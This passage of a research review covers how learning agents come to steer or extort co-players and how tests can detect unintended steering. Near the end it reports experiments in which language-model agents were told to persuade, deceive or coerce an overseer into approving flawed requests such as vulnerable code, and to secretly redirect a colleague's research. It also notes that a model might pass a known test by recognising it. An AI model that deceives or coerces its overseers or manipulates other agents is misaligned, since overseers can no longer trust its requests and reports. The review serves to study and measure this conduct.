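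The agent doesn't settle into steady cooperation either. If it cooperated 95% of the time for long enough, its rare defections would mostly follow cooperation, and their average reward would rise to about 0.45, well above the average for cooperating. The agent would then switch to a run of defections, which would lower their average reward again. In the failing runs, both averages stayed around −0.07. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a general result by Bell and colleagues from 2021 that is consistent with this pattern. When rewards depend on the policy itself, agents that learn action values can't converge to a policy whose actions stop looking best once the agent has adopted it. Such a policy is called not ratifiable.

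### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping to hide the incentive again. It runs several copies of the environment, one per learner, and after each step it moves every learner to a different copy in a fixed rotation. If a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its environment, the next learner there gets the benefit.

Swapping environments reverses the outcome of the five-agent example. If each agent moves into the environment its neighbour has just left, the first defector keeps finding environments that cooperators have improved, at least for a while. The cooperator that follows it gets −1 and is replaced. With the same replacement rule, all five agents are defecting by step 7.

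In the experiments, swapping brought behaviour in both unit tests close to that of the plain learners. Q-learning also passed every run with swapping, because an agent's current state no longer depended on its own last action. The main exception was small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and copying after every step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time, which passes under the majority rule although the agents are not fully myopic.

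The method assumes that the copies don't affect one another and that each learner moves on before the outer loop next acts, which requires more learners than there are steps in an interval. The copies must also stay similar enough for one policy to suit them all. These conditions would be hard to meet with a learning co-player. A designer could rotate agents among several co-players, but each co-player would soon have its own history. An agent that met the same co-player again might still benefit from what it had taught that co-player.

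### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender, much like the one by Farquhar and colleagues in the last section. It could change what its users liked and, by affecting their loyalty, which users it had.

Each recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a user would click. The researchers compared 20 independent recommenders with 20 under population-based training, which copied the most accurate ones every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the user base and users' interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

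Because any accurate recommender would cause some of this shift, Krueger and colleagues also compared the shift at equal accuracy. Recommenders under population-based training caused more shift than the others only above 60% accuracy, and below that they caused less. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, a test on a weak learner could miss the incentive's effect.

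Equal accuracy is an imperfect control, though, because a narrower user base is easier to predict, which itself raises accuracy. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the rate or extent of the shift under population-based training, and it slowed learning in the recommenders without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. That is plausible, but the experiment still lacks the check that made the unit tests convincing, where removing the opportunity to benefit also removed the behaviour.

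The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings. It held when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the user base changed faster than individual users' interests. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the environment, so the simulation can't show how often real recommenders behave this way.

### What a pass or a failure means

The unit tests evaluate training methods. A failure shows that a method can reveal an incentive its designer meant to hide, while a pass shows only that it did not do so in that environment, with that population size, interval and starting point. Q-learning passed in 20 of 30 runs even under conditions chosen to make it fail, so a single run would probably have missed the problem.

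The tests also use a very short delay. A cooperative act brings its full benefit at the next step, whereas an extortioner in the reciprocity example may wait hundreds of batches for its co-player to change. A training method might reveal the quick incentive but never the slow one. It might also do the reverse, if selection is rare but uses long records.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, considers how to apply the dilemma test to language models. One option is to describe the goal in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. The author prefers to fine-tune the model in the test environment with myopic reinforcement learning, and would treat a failure there as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. A model might cooperate because it imitates far-sighted people in its training data, or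 pass because it recognises a published test. The post proposes the experiment but reports no results.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied population-based training to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight models in parallel on puzzles, mathematics and tool use, and copied the weights of strong models over those that had fallen well behind. They write that the method had seen little use in this setting. They scored the models on a fixed validation set, which a model's earlier answers can't make easier, so there was no incentive to shift the data. There would be such an incentive if a developer chose between models by their ratings from regular users, or by their returns against co-players that were still learning.

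### From a past self to a learning co-player

The main limit of these experiments is that none of them includes a learning co-player. The learner influences a variance, a record of its own last move, or a simulated user that follows a fixed rule. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that the correlation route also works between two learning agents.

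In their simplest pricing game, two firms each charge 0.5 or 2. If both charge 2, each earns 1, and if both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If they differ, the cheaper firm earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. A firm always does better in the current round by charging 0.5. Each firm uses Q-learning with a discount of 0 and remembers earlier rounds only through one estimate for each price.

Depending on their initial estimates, the firms can nevertheless keep returning to the high price:

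1. While both charge 2, one of them tries 0.5, earns 1.25 and starts to prefer it.
2. The other firm now earns nothing at 2, so it soon switches too.
3. Both earn 0.625, and their estimates for the low price fall.
4. Their estimates for the high price have hardly changed, because they rarely try it during this phase. Those estimates still reflect the time when both charged 2, so both firms go back to it.

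Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The two sets of estimates rise and fall together, so neither firm spends long enough alone at the high price to learn how little profit that earns. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes similar behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma between two Q-learners. Their estimates for the two actions stayed close together until both players switched at the same moment to a long phase of cooperation. Other periods of close estimates ended in long phases of defection.

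More exploration can break the link, but in one of Banchio and Mantegazza's prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperation is especially rewarding, two learners with identical starting estimates are certain to end in defection only if they choose at random about two thirds of the time. A more practical remedy is for each learner to update its estimates for both actions after every round, using what the action it didn't choose would have earned against the same move by the co-player. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such learners find the dominant action, which is better whatever the other player does. The same change would make Q-learning pass the dilemma test, because defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in either state.

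The two firms exert a large update influence on each other. If a fixed-price seller replaced one firm, the other would learn to charge 0.5, whatever the seller's price was. Each firm keeps returning to a price of 2 only because the other's policy is changing along with its own. Unlike in extortion, both firms gain equally from this. Neither firm's algorithm gives it any credit for its effect on the other.

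## Steering that arises from ordinary reinforcement learning

The pricing firms in the last section steered each other by accident, through a crude learning rule. More capable learners can also learn to steer each other when their objective doesn't explicitly reward influence. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used standard reinforcement learning to train agents to maximise their own return in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to extort co-players that adapted to them, and pairs of such agents ended up cooperating.

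Among earlier shapers, LOLA computes a gradient through its co-player's update, while MFOS and the ShapeLLM agents of Garcia Segura and colleagues collect reward across a co-player's whole learning run. The new agents need neither method because they learn in context, adapting to a co-player within a single game while their weights stay fixed. When a co-player learns this quickly, an agent can steer it and benefit before the game ends, so an ordinary return already rewards steering.

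### Training in a mixed pool

Each game lasts 100 rounds and uses the payoffs from the first section, with 2 added to each. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator earns −1.

The learning agents are small recurrent networks that see the whole history of the game. They play half of their games against another learning agent and half against a tabular agent. Each tabular agent has a fixed policy, defined by the five probabilities described in the first section, which are drawn at random. The learning agents are not told which kind of co-player they face, so they have to infer it from the play.

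Most random co-players don't reward cooperation. If tabular agents responded only to their co-player's last move, as in the reciprocity example, and drew a and b at random, a − b would exceed one half for only one agent in eight. Cooperation would be the best policy against those agents, and defection would be best against the rest.

Weis and colleagues compared two training methods. A2C is a close relative of the A3C method used in Cleanup and Harvest, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The second method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the rest of a game, including both players' actions and the agent's own rewards. Before each move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds with this network to estimate the return from each action. It then chooses with

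new probability ∝ predicted probability × exp(0.01 × estimated return)

If one action's estimated return is 10 points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by about 10%. After 20,000 games with the adjusted policy, the program retrains the network on all the games so far. This cycle repeats for 30 phases.

Both methods give an agent credit for changing what a co-player does later in the same game, but not for changing the co-player's weights. The A2C agents discount rewards by a factor of 0.99 per round, so a reward 50 rounds away counts for 61% as much as a reward now, and the PPI agents' simulations include the co-player's reactions. The incentive to steer within a game is therefore explicit, unlike in the unit tests for myopic learners.

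Over ten random seeds, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages. They first trained a PPI agent against tabular agents alone. When they then tested it against particular fixed strategies, it moved to the best reply during the game. This shows that the agent learns in context, but not that another agent can steer that learning, because the partners all had fixed policies.

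The study then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, getting it to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the reward. The frozen agent could change its behaviour only by adapting within each game, so the new agent must have extorted it by influencing that adaptation. This is the study's clearest evidence of steering, because only the new agent was learning across games.

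The size of the reward is harder to interpret. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, which is less than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. Its partner earned even less, which is the evidence of extortion. When the researchers repeated the experiment with A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25, closer to the 1.5 that extortion can approach in the reciprocity example. But its games proceeded irregularly, which suggested a complex adversarial strategy, perhaps tailored to the weaknesses of that one frozen agent.

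In the third experiment, two agents started with the extortion policies and trained against each other. Within a game, each drew the other into cooperating more, and weight updates then reinforced this cooperation from one game to the next. The PPI pairs became cooperative over ten seeds. Over five seeds, the A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The step from extortion to cooperation is therefore less secure than the step from adaptation to extortion. Training a pair that starts from the merely adaptive policy of the first experiment would be a useful control for how much the extortion policies contributed.

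The same behaviour appeared in the mixed pool. Partway through training, agents of both kinds began a game by trying to extort their co-player, and cooperation between learning agents then rose. They mostly defected against a tabular agent that didn't reciprocate.

### Why mutual extortion leads to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained shapers to maximise their total return over a naive learner's training, using exact gradients and policies defined by five probabilities. The shapers learned to extort naive learners even when they started out always defecting. Their final policies were close to Press and Dyson's zero-determinant strategies, whereas random policies were not. When two of these shapers then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate.

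Extortion makes cooperation a learner's best response, and this also applies when the learner is another extortioner. Suppose two agents each cooperate with probability a = 0.6 after the other cooperates and b = 0 after the other defects. In the long run neither cooperates, because each waits for the other to start, and both earn 0. The table shows what happens if one or both become slightly more forgiving:

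| Values of b | First agent cooperates | Second agent cooperates | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0 | 14% | 9% | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first agent gains by forgiving, although its partner gains more. In this simple example, the process then stalls because each agent's a − b has fallen to one half, so neither gains by cooperating more. A naive learner would give both agents a reason to raise a − b again, since it moves towards cooperation only when a − b is above one half. The shapers in the experiment had richer policies and went on to cooperate without a naive learner.

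However, they needed naive learners to get started. Across 32 seeds, agents that trained with both naive learners and other shapers learned to cooperate, while agents that trained only with other shapers stayed in mutual defection. A shaper that trains only with other shapers never encounters a co-player that learns in response to its behaviour, so its training gives it no evidence that rewarding cooperation would increase its own return.

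Constant defection stops being an equilibrium when the pool includes naive learners. A defector gains by sometimes cooperating after a naive learner has cooperated, because this teaches the learner to cooperate more. Meulemans and colleagues checked this by starting agents at a 1% chance of cooperating. The agents quickly learned to shape the naive learners, later learned to open with cooperation, and then began cooperating with each other.

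The same account explains why pairs of LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few updates ahead but earn little when they look 20 ahead. At 20, each treats the other as a naive learner that will give in, so both try to extort. To confirm this, the researchers fixed one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it, and the policy extorted the learner. Two agents that do badly together may therefore each be able to steer a different learner.

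#### Credit for a small effect on many games

To extend the result beyond exact gradients, Meulemans and colleagues derived a training method called COALA-PG. It addresses a problem of scale. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of B games played in parallel, so one action in one game contributes only about 1/B of the update. But that update changes the learner's behaviour in all B games of the next episode. COALA-PG therefore gives each action this credit:

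(1/B) × (remaining reward in this game's current episode + rewards from all B games in later episodes)

The MFOS formula leaves out the factor 1/B on the current episode's reward. The prisoner's dilemma experiments run 16 games in parallel, so the formula gives the current episode 16 times too much weight, which obscures the benefit of shaping.

Recurrent agents trained with COALA-PG extorted naive learners. In a pool where three quarters of the co-players were naive learners, these agents also cooperated with each other, without labels identifying their co-players. Agents trained with the MFOS formula in the same pool ended up defecting.

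Lee and colleagues independently reproduced only some of these results. They rebuilt COALA-PG from its published description because no code was available. Their version learned to extort naive learners faster than the original, but didn't reproduce the cooperation in the mixed pool, scoring 0.035 on a test that required 0.5. An error in the reconstruction may explain this failure. Still, the claim that shapers extort naive learners now has better independent support than the claim that a mixed pool leads them to cooperate.

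### What the ablations leave open

Weis and colleagues changed the mixed pool in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection with both training methods.

One ablation removed the tabular agents, so that each agent trained against only one other learning agent. This was the only change for A2C. PPI agents normally start with a network trained on 200,000 games between random tabular agents, and the ablation also replaced those games with games of random moves. So the PPI result doesn't show whether the early training or the later opponents mattered more.

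The other ablation kept the tabular agents but identified every co-player. At the start of a game, an agent received either a tabular co-player's full policy or a blank marker for a learning agent. According to the researchers, agents no longer had to infer whom they were playing, so they didn't develop the adaptation that makes them open to extortion.

But labels also let an agent use one policy for tabular agents and another for learners. What it learned from tabular agents that reciprocate would then not affect how it treated learners, and its games with learners would resemble training without the pool. This explanation also predicts mutual defection. A label that revealed only whether a co-player was learning would help separate the two explanations, because agents would still have to infer the tabular policies.

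Both ablations concern the conditions for cooperation, but cooperation can have causes other than steering. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which sets out the framework behind PPI, describes one such cause. An agent that expects similar agents to behave alike can treat its own planned action as evidence about what a similar co-player will do. It may then cooperate because it expects the co-player to cooperate too, without trying to change what the co-player learns.

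Expecting similar agents to cooperate can't be the whole explanation. The A2C agents also cooperated in the mixed pool, though they don't use a predictive model to plan their moves. The PPI agents defected without the pool, even though they were still playing against agents of the same design. And this expectation wouldn't lead one agent to extort another. It could still account for some of the cooperation between PPI agents, but the published comparisons don't measure how much.

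### Freezing the weights does not freeze the learner

Freezing a co-player's weights rules out update influence for the learner in the reciprocity example, because that learner changes p only when it updates between batches. Freezing does not rule it out for an agent that learns in context, as the extortion of the frozen agent shows.

A co-player with fixed weights might play 100 rounds as follows. It cooperates in 10 of the first 20 rounds, chosen at random, and uses the replies to estimate the agent's a and b. If its estimate of a − b is above one half, it cooperates for the remaining 80 rounds, and otherwise it defects.

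| Agent's policy | Co-player cooperates in rounds 1–20 | In rounds 21–100 | Over the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Constant defection | 50% | 0% | 10% |

The agent's policy completely determines how the co-player behaves for 80 rounds, but the co-player's weights are the same after either game, and it starts the next game with random moves again. A researcher who compared its weights, or its opening behaviour from game to game, would find no update influence.

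A test that changes one action at a time would also find no effect. Changing one of the agent's first 20 replies shifts the estimate of a − b by only 0.1, too little to change the co-player's decision in either case.

An agent can exploit the same co-player once it stops adapting. If the agent played tit-for-tat for 20 rounds to teach the co-player to cooperate, then defected for 80, it would average about 1.7 per round, more than the 1.5 that extortion can approach.

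Measuring this influence requires control over the co-player's memory as well as its weights. Clearing the memory at chosen points in the game shows how much of the effect disappears, but a co-player may need some memory to play competently. Even tit-for-tat has to remember the last move. A network trained on full histories might also behave strangely when its history vanishes. A better option is to freeze the weights and replace the co-player's history with one recorded with a different partner, such as a random player. Comparing its next moves under the two histories then shows what difference the history made, while keeping its inputs familiar.

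As in the first section, the result is action influence if the history counts as part of the situation, and update influence if it counts as learned state. For a co-player that learns in context, treating the history as learned state is more useful because it separates a momentary reaction from a lasting change of strategy.

Weis and colleagues suggest that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots, could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they already learn in context and train on diverse behaviour. Their evidence comes from networks with 128 hidden units playing a single game. The measurement problem extends beyond such networks, because a language model with frozen weights can still change its strategy in response to earlier rounds recorded in its prompt.

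### A learned update rule that shapes

Lee and colleagues asked whether shaping would also appear in Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS), the learned update rule described in the first section. After each match, the rule takes as input the agent's payoffs and its record of the match, including how often the co-player cooperated in each situation.

The objective has no explicit term for shaping, but it rewards shaping because training maximises the agent's average return over lifetimes of 100 matches, with extra weight on the early matches, while many of its co-players keep learning. In the first stage, games against naive learners and games against copies of the rule each received 40% of the training weight, and games against near-constant cooperators and defectors received the rest. Later stages added opponents trained to exploit the rule, but still gave naive learners a quarter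 of the weight. DUOS therefore tests whether shaping can arise without a formula for it, but not whether it can arise under an objective meant to exclude it.

The main evidence is the first section's replay, with the agent's final policy fixed from the start. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing. The full comparison, over five training seeds with 128 lifetimes each, was:

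| | Actual run | Final policy fixed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| Agent's reward per round in the last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| Agent's reward per round over all 50 matches | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's reward per round over all 50 matches | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The learner averaged less than the 1 point per round it could have guaranteed by always defecting. It also learned faster than any naive learner used to train the rule, so the effect isn't limited to the learning speeds seen in training.

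The replay shows that the agent's policy changes mattered, but not that the rule produced them in response to the learner. A fixed timetable can also exploit a learner, as the section on trained shapers showed with the plan of playing tit-for-tat for ten batches and then alternating it with defection. A further control could record the agent's policies from one lifetime and replay them, in the same order, against learners with different starting policies. If those learners cooperated just as much, the rule would have produced an effective timetable. If they cooperated less, its success would depend on adjusting to each learner. Both would count as update influence, but only the second would involve tracking what the co-player has learned.

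The tournament results are weaker evidence about steering. DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Much of its lead came from the 3.96 points per round it earned against the naive learner.

Copies of the rule cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds, which Lee and colleagues also consider consistent with shaping. A simpler explanation is that, in games between copies, training credited each agent with the average of both agents' returns, so helping the other copy directly increased an agent's own credited return. A variant trained only against copies of itself, with no naive learners, reached full cooperation within about ten matches. Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers need naive learners to escape mutual defection, but the two results are compatible because their shapers were self-interested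 and these copies shared their rewards.

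## Testing a finished agent for steering it was not meant to do

A designer may have meant to leave steering out of an agent's objective, but the objective is poor evidence about the finished agent. Population-based training can bring back an incentive that a discount of zero was supposed to hide, and an ordinary return can reward steering within a single game. Someone who receives a finished agent therefore has to test it. Four tests are useful, and they answer different questions:

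| Test | What the researcher does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Paired runs | Trains identical learners with the agent and with a comparison policy | Does the agent change what the co-player learns? |
| Frozen co-player | Switches off the co-player's adaptation | Would the agent's behaviour pay if nobody learned from it? |
| Swapped update | Gives the co-player the update it would have made with the comparison policy | How much of the agent's return depends on steering? |
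| Retraining | Repeats the agent's training in a world where steering gains it nothing | Did the gain from steering produce the behaviour? |

The reciprocity example can illustrate all four. The agent is the extortioner with a = 0.51 and b = 0, the comparison policy always defects, and the learner starts at p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.05.

### Paired runs

The researcher trains one copy of the learner with the agent and another with the comparison policy, then compares what the two have learned. The learner's gradient is −1 with constant defection and +0.02 with the extortioner.

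| Batches | p with the extortioner | p with constant defection | Update influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.45 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Nearly all of the difference in the first ten batches comes from the defector, which pulls its learner down while the extortioner's learner hardly changes. If the equalizer were the baseline instead, the influence after ten batches would be only 0.01, so the choice of baseline matters as much here as it did for natural drift.

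A large difference shows that the agent steers the learner relative to the comparison policy. It doesn't show that the agent gains from this.

### Freezing the co-player

At p = 0.5 the extortioner earns −1.255 per round and a constant defector earns −1, so the extortioner gives up about 0.26 per round. If the researcher freezes the learner there, the extortioner never recovers this loss. If the learner keeps learning, the extortioner eventually earns −0.51 per round and the defector −2. The extortioner is ahead in total after the seventh batch, mostly because the defector's learner cooperates less and less, its p having fallen from 0.5 to 0.15 by then.

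Freezing the co-player therefore shows that this policy makes sense only as a way to influence what the co-player learns. The extortioner's policy is fixed, so it behaves the same way whether or not its co-player is learning, but an agent with memory might change its behaviour. Shaper, the agent trained by Khan and colleagues, switched to the best reply when its co-player stopped learning, which is evidence that its behaviour depended on the co-player's learning.

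If the co-player adapts in context, the researcher has to replace its history as well as freeze its weights, as the last section explained.

Freezing a co-player's learning has a drawback as a control, because it also removes everything the co-player would have learned from any other partner. An agent that carries heavy objects with a beginner may earn less reward when the beginner is frozen because the beginner never gets better at carrying.

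### Swapping the co-player's update

To avoid this problem, the researcher can train two copies of the co-player, one playing with the agent and the other with the comparison policy. After each batch, both copies receive the update computed from play with the comparison policy. The agent then faces a learner that changes as it would have without the agent. This is the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues, used to measure an agent instead of to train it.

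The agent's loss is its normal return minus its return with the swapped updates. The extortioner loses nothing in the first batch, because no update has happened yet. It loses 0.08 per round in the second batch and 0.76 in the eleventh. Once learning has finished, it gets −2 instead of −0.51, a loss of 1.49.

The loss can also be negative. In Kim and colleagues' two-number game, the agent trained without the peer-learning term ended with a payoff of zero. If its opponent had stayed at 1, as it would have with an agent that started at zero, the payoff would have been 2.5.

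Changing one player at a time can split a difference in return incorrectly. In the long run, the extortioner earns 1.49 more than the defector. If only the learner changed and the agent kept defecting, the agent would gain 2. If only the agent's policy changed and the learner never cooperated, the agent would gain nothing. These two effects add up to 2 instead of 1.49 because the extortioner reciprocates only when the learner cooperates. The correct sum is 2 from the learner's cooperation minus the 0.51 that the extortioner loses by reciprocating.

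*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proves a formula of this kind for the effect of a single action. The action's effect equals the effect that passes through all the agents' later actions, minus the effect of undoing the action's influence on the environment while the later actions stay changed. In the paper's example, a simulated clinician and an AI assistant fail to save a patient with sepsis. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at one step, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. The researchers attribute 45.6% of this effect to what the clinician and the assistant would have done afterwards, and the rest to the patient's condition.

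Every policy in that example stays fixed, so the formula separates the routes by which actions have influence but does not cover learning. It also relies on a record of what happened, and several causal models can fit the same record but differ on what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues need an extra assumption about the noise to choose between these models, which a researcher can avoid if they can rerun the learner with swapped updates.

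### Retraining when steering no longer pays

The tests so far measure what steering does and how much the agent benefits from it. To find out whether the agent learned to steer because of that benefit, the researcher has to go back to training.

Suppose the extortioner was trained over many learning runs, each with a new learner that started at p = 0.5. The researcher repeats this training but gives every learner swapped updates. The learner's p now follows the same path whatever the agent does. Replying to cooperation with cooperation only lowers the agent's reward, so the best policy is constant defection. If the original training produced extortion because of its effect on learners, the new training should produce defection.

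Krueger and colleagues ran something close to this test when they added context swapping, which removed most of the cooperation in their unit tests.

Continuing to train the finished agent would take less computation, but the result would be less informative. Training removes any habit that lowers reward, including one that a programmer wrote by hand and that has nothing to do with steering. It can also leave a habit in place because the habit no longer affects reward. With a learner that always defects, the value of a has no effect on the agent's payoff, so training would leave a at 0.51 even though steering now gains the agent nothing.

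### A tit-for-tat player that looks like a shaper

Suppose another agent trained only with partners whose policies never changed. Some played tit-for-tat and the others always defected. The agent learns tit-for-tat, which in the long run earns −1 per round with the tit-for-tat partners and −2 with the defectors. No policy does better with either. The agent's training never rewarded it for changing what a partner learned.

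If a researcher now tests this agent with the learner from the reciprocity example, it looks like an even stronger shaper than the extortioner:

| Test | Extortioner | Tit-for-tat learned with fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Paired runs: learner's p after ten batches (0 with constant defection) | 0.51 | 1 |
| Frozen co-player: payoff given up per round at p = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Swapped update: long-run loss per round | 1.49 | 1.00 |
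| Retraining: policy that emerges | Constant defection | Tit-for-tat |

Only retraining can show whether an agent plays tit-for-tat because it steers learners. The partners in this agent's original training made no updates, so there are no learning partners to replace with fixed ones, and repeating the training produces tit-for-tat again. The agent will still steer a learner it meets into full cooperation, but that is not why it plays tit-for-tat.

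To get this result, the researcher has to repeat the agent's own training with its own partners. If both agents instead trained with the learner from the test and swapped updates, both would end up defecting, and the difference between them would disappear.

### From effect to purpose

Two causal theories explain why retraining can reveal a purpose when the other tests can't. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If someone moved the cheese to the left and the mouse could find out, it would go left. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, however well it stops the water, because it wouldn't adapt to fit a wider pipe.

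They also use this adaptation to test for goal-directed influence. A system is trying to influence something only if changing how its actions affect that thing would change how it acts.

The theory distinguishes changes made before a system settles on its policy from changes made afterwards. Freezing the co-player or swapping its updates after training is the second kind, and a fixed policy can't respond to it. By the theory's definition, a finished policy is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat, which won't adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, though its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. A test of purpose should therefore cover the whole process that made the agent, including any outer loop that selected it.

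Kenton and colleagues analyze a recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, an idea mentioned earlier. If engineers make the predictions with a user model fitted to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model, which changes the reward and then the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to the way it influences people, although the diagram of its incentives seemed to rule this out. A researcher who repeated the training but kept the old user model would miss this effect.

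The definition also suggests a stricter form of retraining, in which the researcher changes what it takes to steer instead of making steering worthless. Suppose the rewards were changed so that the learner benefited from cooperating only when a − b was above 0.7. A process that selects extortion for its effect should then produce an agent whose a is just above 0.7. Such a precise shift is hard to explain in any other way, whereas an agent might stop extorting simply because the new training went badly.

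#### Intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an agent as intending an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that other action also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if it were going to be destroyed anyway.

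The extortioner intends the learner's cooperation by this standard. If the learner were certain to cooperate, constant defection would earn 0 per round, which is better than −0.51.

The same sum for the tit-for-tat player gives 0 against −1, which would wrongly suggest the same intention. The definition depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, and Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome it believes it can't influence. An agent that has met only fixed partners has no reason to believe that its replies change what a partner learns.

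Researchers can rarely inspect such beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, under which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. They apply this to an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end. It had collected coins throughout training without intending to, much as the tit-for-tat player steers learners.

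The two definitions agree only for a system that finds the best policy in every altered world and never switches policy without a gain. Real systems don't meet this standard. Ward and colleagues concede that almost anything that adapts may count as having intent under the behavioural definition.

They also report a case that counts against the definition. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped translating once the user was guaranteed to know how. More plausibly, GPT-4 inferred from the added sentence what the text was about, or gave more weight to avoiding harm because of it.

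A test for steering can fail in the same way if it changes more than whether steering benefits the agent. A frozen co-player is also more predictable than a learning one, and an agent might respond to that alone. As a safeguard, the researcher can run a placebo, swapping in updates from a learner that trained with a second copy of the same agent. The procedure is identical, but the learner still develops as it would have with the original agent. If the agent's behaviour or return still changes a lot, the swapping itself is responsible. A steering test could make the error in the CoinRun case or the opposite error in the C-4 case, and a placebo protects only against the C-4 error.

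An agent can also have several reasons for one policy, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice. Suppose an agent trained with both fixed reciprocators and learners, and either group alone would have taught it tit-for-tat. Making steering worthless would leave its policy unchanged, so the researcher might conclude that steering had played no part. To detect the role of steering, the researcher would have to remove the fixed reciprocators and then compare training with and without a gain from steering.

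### Influence between language models

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues ran paired comparisons with current language models. In three of their five environments, one agent asks an overseer to approve a flawed request, such as code with a known vulnerability. The researchers told the agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the approval rate with the rate in runs without that instruction. Persuasion raised the approval rate by 19 percentage points, deception by 31 and coercion by 6.

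These figures measure the effect of giving the instruction, which agents don't always follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs. Comparing the baseline with only the agents that tried to follow the instruction would be unfair, because those agents may differ from the ones that refused.

The researchers therefore also use the instruction as an instrumental variable, a method from economics and medicine. Suppose 40 of 100 agents attempt coercion when told to, none do otherwise, and the instruction raises approvals from 10 to 16. The six extra approvals must come from the 40 attempts, so each attempt raises the chance of approval by 15 percentage points on average. This holds only if the instruction affects approvals solely through the attempts.

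| Capability | Effect of the instruction | Effect among agents that tried | Estimate from the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 18.0 | 20.4 |
| Deception | 31.2 | 34.3 | 41.7 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 13.1 | 9.5 |

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the condition only partly holds, because runs with an instruction continued after a rejection, while baseline runs stopped at the overseer's first decision. The instruction therefore also gave the overseer more chances to say yes. After allowing for this, they estimate about 36 points for deception and about 6 for coercion. The method would suit a steering test in which a researcher tells an agent not to steer and the agent obeys only some of the time.

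#### Redirecting a colleague's research

The environment closest to steering has two research agents that work on the same problem and read each other's posts on a shared forum. In the baseline, both pursue their assigned directions in good faith. In the other runs, one has a hidden instruction to draw its colleague towards a particular direction, using only its posts. Another language model reads the colleague's whole record and scores from 0 to 1 how far its research has moved. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a change of direction.

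The hidden instruction raised the rate of changes by an average of 21 percentage points over the baseline, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was paired with itself.

The baseline runs are also relevant to unintended steering, because nobody had told either Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to influence anyone. With Grok 4.1 Fast as the colleague, changes of direction happened in about 14% of 51 runs beside Claude and in none of 51 runs beside Gemini. Claude's honest results may have been more convincing, and the other tests would be needed to find out whether steering also contributed to the difference.

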